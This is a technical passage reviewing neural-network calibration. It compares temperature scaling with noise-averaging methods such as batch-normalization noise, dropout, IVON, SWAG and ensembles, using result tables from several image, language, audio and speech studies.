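Classifiers trained without noise are often overconfident, and Wenger and colleagues describe one cause. Once a linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly, its weights keep growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy stays the same, but the loss on any misclassified test example keeps rising. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small network with two hidden layers.

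Temperature scaling corrects this after training. A network computes a score for each class, and the method divides all the scores by a number $T$, chosen to work best on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. (This $T$ acts on the outputs and is unrelated to the temperature of a tempered posterior.) If there are two classes and the chosen class scores 4 higher than the other, its probability is 0.98 without scaling and 0.88 with $T = 2$. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same, and each prediction still takes only one run of the network.

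Averaging over noise can have almost the same effect. If the lead of 4 varies between noise draws with a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability is about 0.87, which is what $T = 2.1$ gives without noise. If the spread were equally wide on every input, averaging dozens of runs would achieve little more than temperature scaling. Averaging does better only if the spread is wider on inputs the network is likely to get wrong, or if averaging improves the choice of class on some inputs.

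### Learned scale noise on CIFAR-10

Shekhovtsov and Flach measured how much it helps to average predictions over their learned scale noise. They trained the same image classifier with several normalization methods and did not use the test set for any tuning. The single-pass column shows results with the mean scales, and the last two columns show results from averaging the predicted probabilities over random scales.

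| Method | Test accuracy | Negative log-likelihood, single pass | 10 draws | 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 90.7% | 1.45 | – | – |
| Batch normalization | 92.7% | 0.34 | – | – |
| Batch normalization, weight vectors of length 1 | 94.1% | 0.29 | – | – |
| Weight normalization, learned noise | 93.5% | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Analytic normalization, learned noise | 94.4% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

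Averaging predictions over the noise nearly halved the loss of both networks with learned noise, and ten draws gave most of the improvement. In a single pass, both had a higher loss than the batch-normalized networks. Shekhovtsov and Flach did not average the batch-normalized networks' predictions over random minibatches. Doing so would probably have narrowed the final gap.

The single-pass figures also suggest that temperature scaling would have helped a lot. At the weight-normalized network's accuracy, a rule that always gave the chosen class a probability of 93.5 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.38. The network had 0.48, so its varying confidence was worse than a constant one. A fitted temperature would probably have achieved a good part of the drop to 0.24, but the experiment did not include one.

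With weight normalization, the validation loss was 0.75 without noise, 0.4 after training with learned noise and predicting in a single pass, and 0.25 after averaging predictions over ten draws of the noise. Training with noise therefore accounts for 70 per cent of the improvement.

Shekhovtsov and Flach also tested whether the confidence values identify images likely to be misclassified. They let the classifier decline the test images whose predictions had the highest entropy. When it declined about 40 per cent of the images, the error on the rest was close to zero. Each prediction took only a single pass, and the networks with learned noise did about as well as those with batch normalization.

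### Random minibatches at test time

Monte Carlo batch normalization leaves training unchanged, so any gain comes from averaging predictions. Teye and colleagues applied it to a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained with minibatches of 32. The ordinary network, with fixed normalization statistics, had a negative log-likelihood of 0.32. A single pass with a random minibatch was worse, at 0.36. Averaging two passes matched the ordinary network, eight gave 0.29, and 32 or more gave 0.28. They did not compare these figures with temperature scaling.

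Their regression experiments did include a comparable baseline. On eight small datasets, they trained networks with two hidden layers and compared the noisy predictions with predictions that used the same variance for every input, fitted on validation data. The noisy method's label noise, $1/\tau$, is also a single constant fitted this way, so the comparison mainly shows what is added by a spread that varies with the input.

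They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the score of the constant variance and 100 is the score from choosing the best variance for each test point after seeing its outcome. They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalizes outliers less heavily than log-likelihood does.

| Dataset | Batch normalization, log-likelihood | Batch normalization, CRPS | Dropout, log-likelihood | Dropout, CRPS |
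|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 10.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Concrete | −36.4 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| Energy | 10.9 | 5.8 | −14.3 | 1.4 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Power plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Protein | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Yacht | 45.6 | −56.4 | −41.5 | 21.4 |

Monte Carlo batch normalization beat the constant variance on seven of the eight datasets by each score, though the exception was a different dataset for each. On four datasets its gain was below 3 by both scores. The yacht results contradict each other, perhaps because that test set has only 60 examples. Teye and colleagues note that the upper limit is almost unreachable and that a constant variance is already a reasonable estimate. Even so, most of the usable uncertainty came from the constant variance, which is a single fitted number.

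Atanov and colleagues tested their version, stochastic batch normalization, alone and together with two other methods, dropout and an ensemble of six separately trained networks. Two of the three classifiers were trained on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images of the classes seen in training.

| Network | Batch noise alone | Dropout | Dropout with batch noise | Ensemble | Ensemble with batch noise |
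|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| VGG-11, five classes | 0.302 | 0.155 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, five classes | 0.255 | – | – | 0.138 | 0.110 |

Adding batch noise lowered the loss in every combination, by a fifth for the ResNet ensemble. Batch noise alone was much worse than dropout or an ensemble and gave overconfident predictions. The noise is small, so averaging over it alone can only slightly reduce a network's confidence. The comparison includes neither a plain network nor one with temperature scaling, so it does not show how much batch noise helps by itself or whether temperature scaling would have improved the ensembles as much.

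### IVON on images and text

Shen and colleagues reported separate results for IVON's mean weights and for predictions averaged over 64 draws from $q$. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| Dataset and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.917 (0.038) | 0.884 (0.035) | 0.869 (0.022) |
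| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.811 (0.138) | 1.776 (0.150) | 1.528 (0.019) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.083 (0.113) | 1.284 (0.152) | 0.912 (0.021) |

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, about two thirds of the gain in log-likelihood came from training with noise. On the smaller datasets, almost all of the gain came from averaging predictions. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights alone were worse than the SGD weights, and averaging cut the calibration error from 0.152 to 0.021 but raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling can also improve calibration with little or no change in accuracy, but the study did not include it.

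Language models trained from scratch with IVON had lower perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word fragment, than those trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer. Perplexity was 12.6 rather than 13.0 for the model with 773 million parameters, and 17.9 rather than 18.1 for the one with 125 million. Averaging over draws from $q$ lowered it further, but only with more than eight draws.

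The comparison with other methods used a small CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-20. In *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) later trained the same architecture with several of these methods as baselines for their own optimizer. Laplace here means the last-layer Laplace approximation. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training, so it puts the sampling argument about minibatch noise into practice.

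| Method | Shen and colleagues: log-likelihood loss | Calibration error | Singh and colleagues: log-likelihood loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.308 | 0.039 |
| Laplace | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.303 | 0.035 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| SWAG | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.251 | 0.009 |
| IVON | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.317 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 0.198 | 0.014 | – | – |
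| Ensemble of five IVON networks | 0.179 | 0.029 | – | – |

Monte Carlo dropout was among the best-calibrated methods in both studies, even though its noise does not shrink with more data or grow where data are missing. Good calibration on images like the training data evidently does not require either property.

IVON did best among the single-network methods in Shen and colleagues' study and worst in Singh and colleagues'. The main difference is accuracy, which was 92.7 per cent in the first study and 89.9 per cent in the second. Singh and colleagues tuned extensively only on a dataset of clothing pictures, where IVON beat SGD, dropout, SWAG and Laplace on log-likelihood, and otherwise used Shen and colleagues' settings. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, IVON's loss was 1.458 and SGD's was 1.334. The best loss, 1.231, came from one of Singh and colleagues' own optimizers, which needs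 only a single pass at test time, though IVON and dropout had lower calibration errors.

The last two rows show why calibration error alone is a poor measure of prediction quality. In the first study, the ensemble of IVON networks had the lowest log-likelihood loss and the highest accuracy, but its calibration error was more than three times that of a single IVON network. Each network was already calibrated, so averaging five of them probably made the predictions underconfident.

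An earlier version of IVON also won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a posterior computed with hundreds of specialized chips. Unlike calibration scores, this result is evidence about closeness to the posterior. But the winning entry combined several separately trained networks, and plain ensembles also come fairly close to a sampled posterior.

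### IVON on speech and other audio in 2026

Two 2026 studies applied IVON to sound. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 8,100 multiple-choice questions about recordings, including whale calls and everyday scenes. The fine-tuning trained only small additions to the weights. The table gives averages over the three parts of the dataset and ten training runs.

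| Training and prediction | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.1% | 0.88 | 0.162 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.4% | 0.68 | 0.117 |
| IVON, 8 draws | 80.4% | 0.62 | 0.100 |

About three quarters of the improvement in both loss and calibration came from training with noise. Chen also measured what share of the questions the model could answer while keeping its error rate below 5 per cent. Over all questions, this share was 42 per cent with AdamW, 56 per cent with IVON's mean weights and 58 per cent with averaging. Temperature scaling could not have produced the gain from training with noise, because it mostly preserves the ranking of answers by confidence and so would hardly change this share. However, the AdamW runs had neither weight decay nor dropout, and another regularizer might have worked just as well.

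This $q$ was far from the ordinary variational solution. Chen set the effective sample size to 10 million, about 1,200 times the number of training questions, which makes $q$ about 35 times narrower than the ordinary solution at the same curvature. Widening $q$ modestly after training improved calibration further but slightly reduced accuracy, and widening it too much made both calibration and accuracy collapse. The amount of widening is also a single number tuned for the quality of the predictions, much like a temperature. With four or fewer draws from $q$, accuracy and the share of answerable questions could be lower than with the mean weights.

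*Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (Abdennadher and Garner, 2026) used IVON with the effective sample size equal to the number of training examples, and averaged predictions over 20 draws of the weights. The networks recognize spoken words using units that send discrete pulses, so a small change in a weight can switch a pulse on or off.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
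|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Adam | 98.1% | 0.055 | 0.0097 |
| Spoken digits | IVON | 99.5% | 0.023 | 0.0103 |
| Speech commands | Adam | 77.0% | 0.806 | 0.0224 |
| Speech commands | IVON | 79.9% | 0.719 | 0.0133 |

On the digits, the loss more than halved while the calibration error hardly changed, so the gain came from better predictions rather than better calibration. The cause of the improvement is uncertain on both datasets because the Adam runs used minibatches of 128 and dropout, while the IVON runs used minibatches of 16 or 32 and no dropout. Smaller minibatches alone can improve a network. Abdennadher and Garner did not report results for the mean weights or for temperature scaling.

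### A direct comparison with temperature scaling

Wenger and colleagues did compare their method, which has no KL term, with temperature scaling in their image experiments. The other baselines were ensembles of five networks, SWAG, two versions of the Laplace approximation and variational learning with independent Gaussians. The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with five random seeds for every method. Except on MNIST, all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

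On clean test images, only ensembles clearly improved accuracy. Temperature scaling, ensembles and the new method all substantially lowered the negative log-likelihood and were consistently the best calibrated. The Laplace approximation and variational learning sometimes had a worse log-likelihood than the ordinary network. To make variational learning competitive, Wenger and colleagues had to average over eight draws per training step and reduce the weight of the KL term in inverse proportion to the number of parameters.

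Their own method also used temperature scaling after training, so its good calibration does not show that the random weights alone would have been enough. They averaged the logarithms of the predicted probabilities over 32 draws, instead of the probabilities themselves. This amounts to averaging the scores, so noise in the scores largely cancels and does little to reduce the network's confidence. They saw no significant difference between the two kinds of averaging, which suggests that the random weights hardly changed the predictions on these images.

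On familiar images, fitting a single number calibrated predictions about as well as much more elaborate methods did. The experiments did not include dropout or batch noise. They also did not cover networks trained from scratch, where the regularizing effect of noise might matter more than in fine-tuning.

### Shifted and unfamiliar data

A temperature chosen on familiar data may be wrong for data of another kind. In the model with two weights and 1,000 training examples at $(1,1)$, the predictive variance at that input is 1.001 under the exact posterior and 1.002 under the best independent Gaussians. A constant variance fitted on held-out examples would be about the same. All three give 95 per cent intervals that contain about 95 per cent of new labels there, so no realistic test on inputs like the training data would tell them apart. At the input $(1,-1)$, the exact predictive variance is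 3, but the independent Gaussians and the constant variance still give about 1. If the true weights come from the prior, the 95 per cent intervals from these two methods contain only 74 per cent of the labels at that input.

Wenger and colleagues tested the same methods on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at the highest severity. Accuracy fell for every method. The ensembles were the most accurate, followed by the new method. Temperature scaling still did consistently well on log-likelihood and calibration error, although its single parameter was fitted on clean validation images. It did better than the two-weight example would suggest, perhaps because corrupted photographs still resemble the training images in most respects.

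The new method had better log-likelihood and calibration than the ensembles on all four corrupted datasets. Part of this advantage may come from the temperature, since the ensembles used the plain average of their members' probabilities. Testing this would require giving the ensembles a temperature too.

One cannot measure calibration on images from classes the network has never seen, because none of its outputs is a correct label for them. Researchers usually test instead whether the network is less certain about these images than about familiar ones. Shen and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers, and Singh and colleagues repeated this test. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

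| Method | Shen and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Laplace | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| SWAG | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| IVON | 89.2% | 83.6% |

The differences between methods are small, often no larger than the variation between training runs. Only SWAG beat the ordinary network in both studies, by 2.2 and 1.5 percentage points. Dropout was better than SGD in one study and worse in the other, even though it was much better calibrated on familiar images in both. Shen and colleagues found that SWAG and IVON beat SGD by a similar two to three points when the unfamiliar images were flowers.

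Atanov and colleagues used the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training as unfamiliar data. Adding batch noise made dropout networks and ensembles less certain about these images, as they should be. Batch noise alone left the network more confident about them than dropout or ensembling did.
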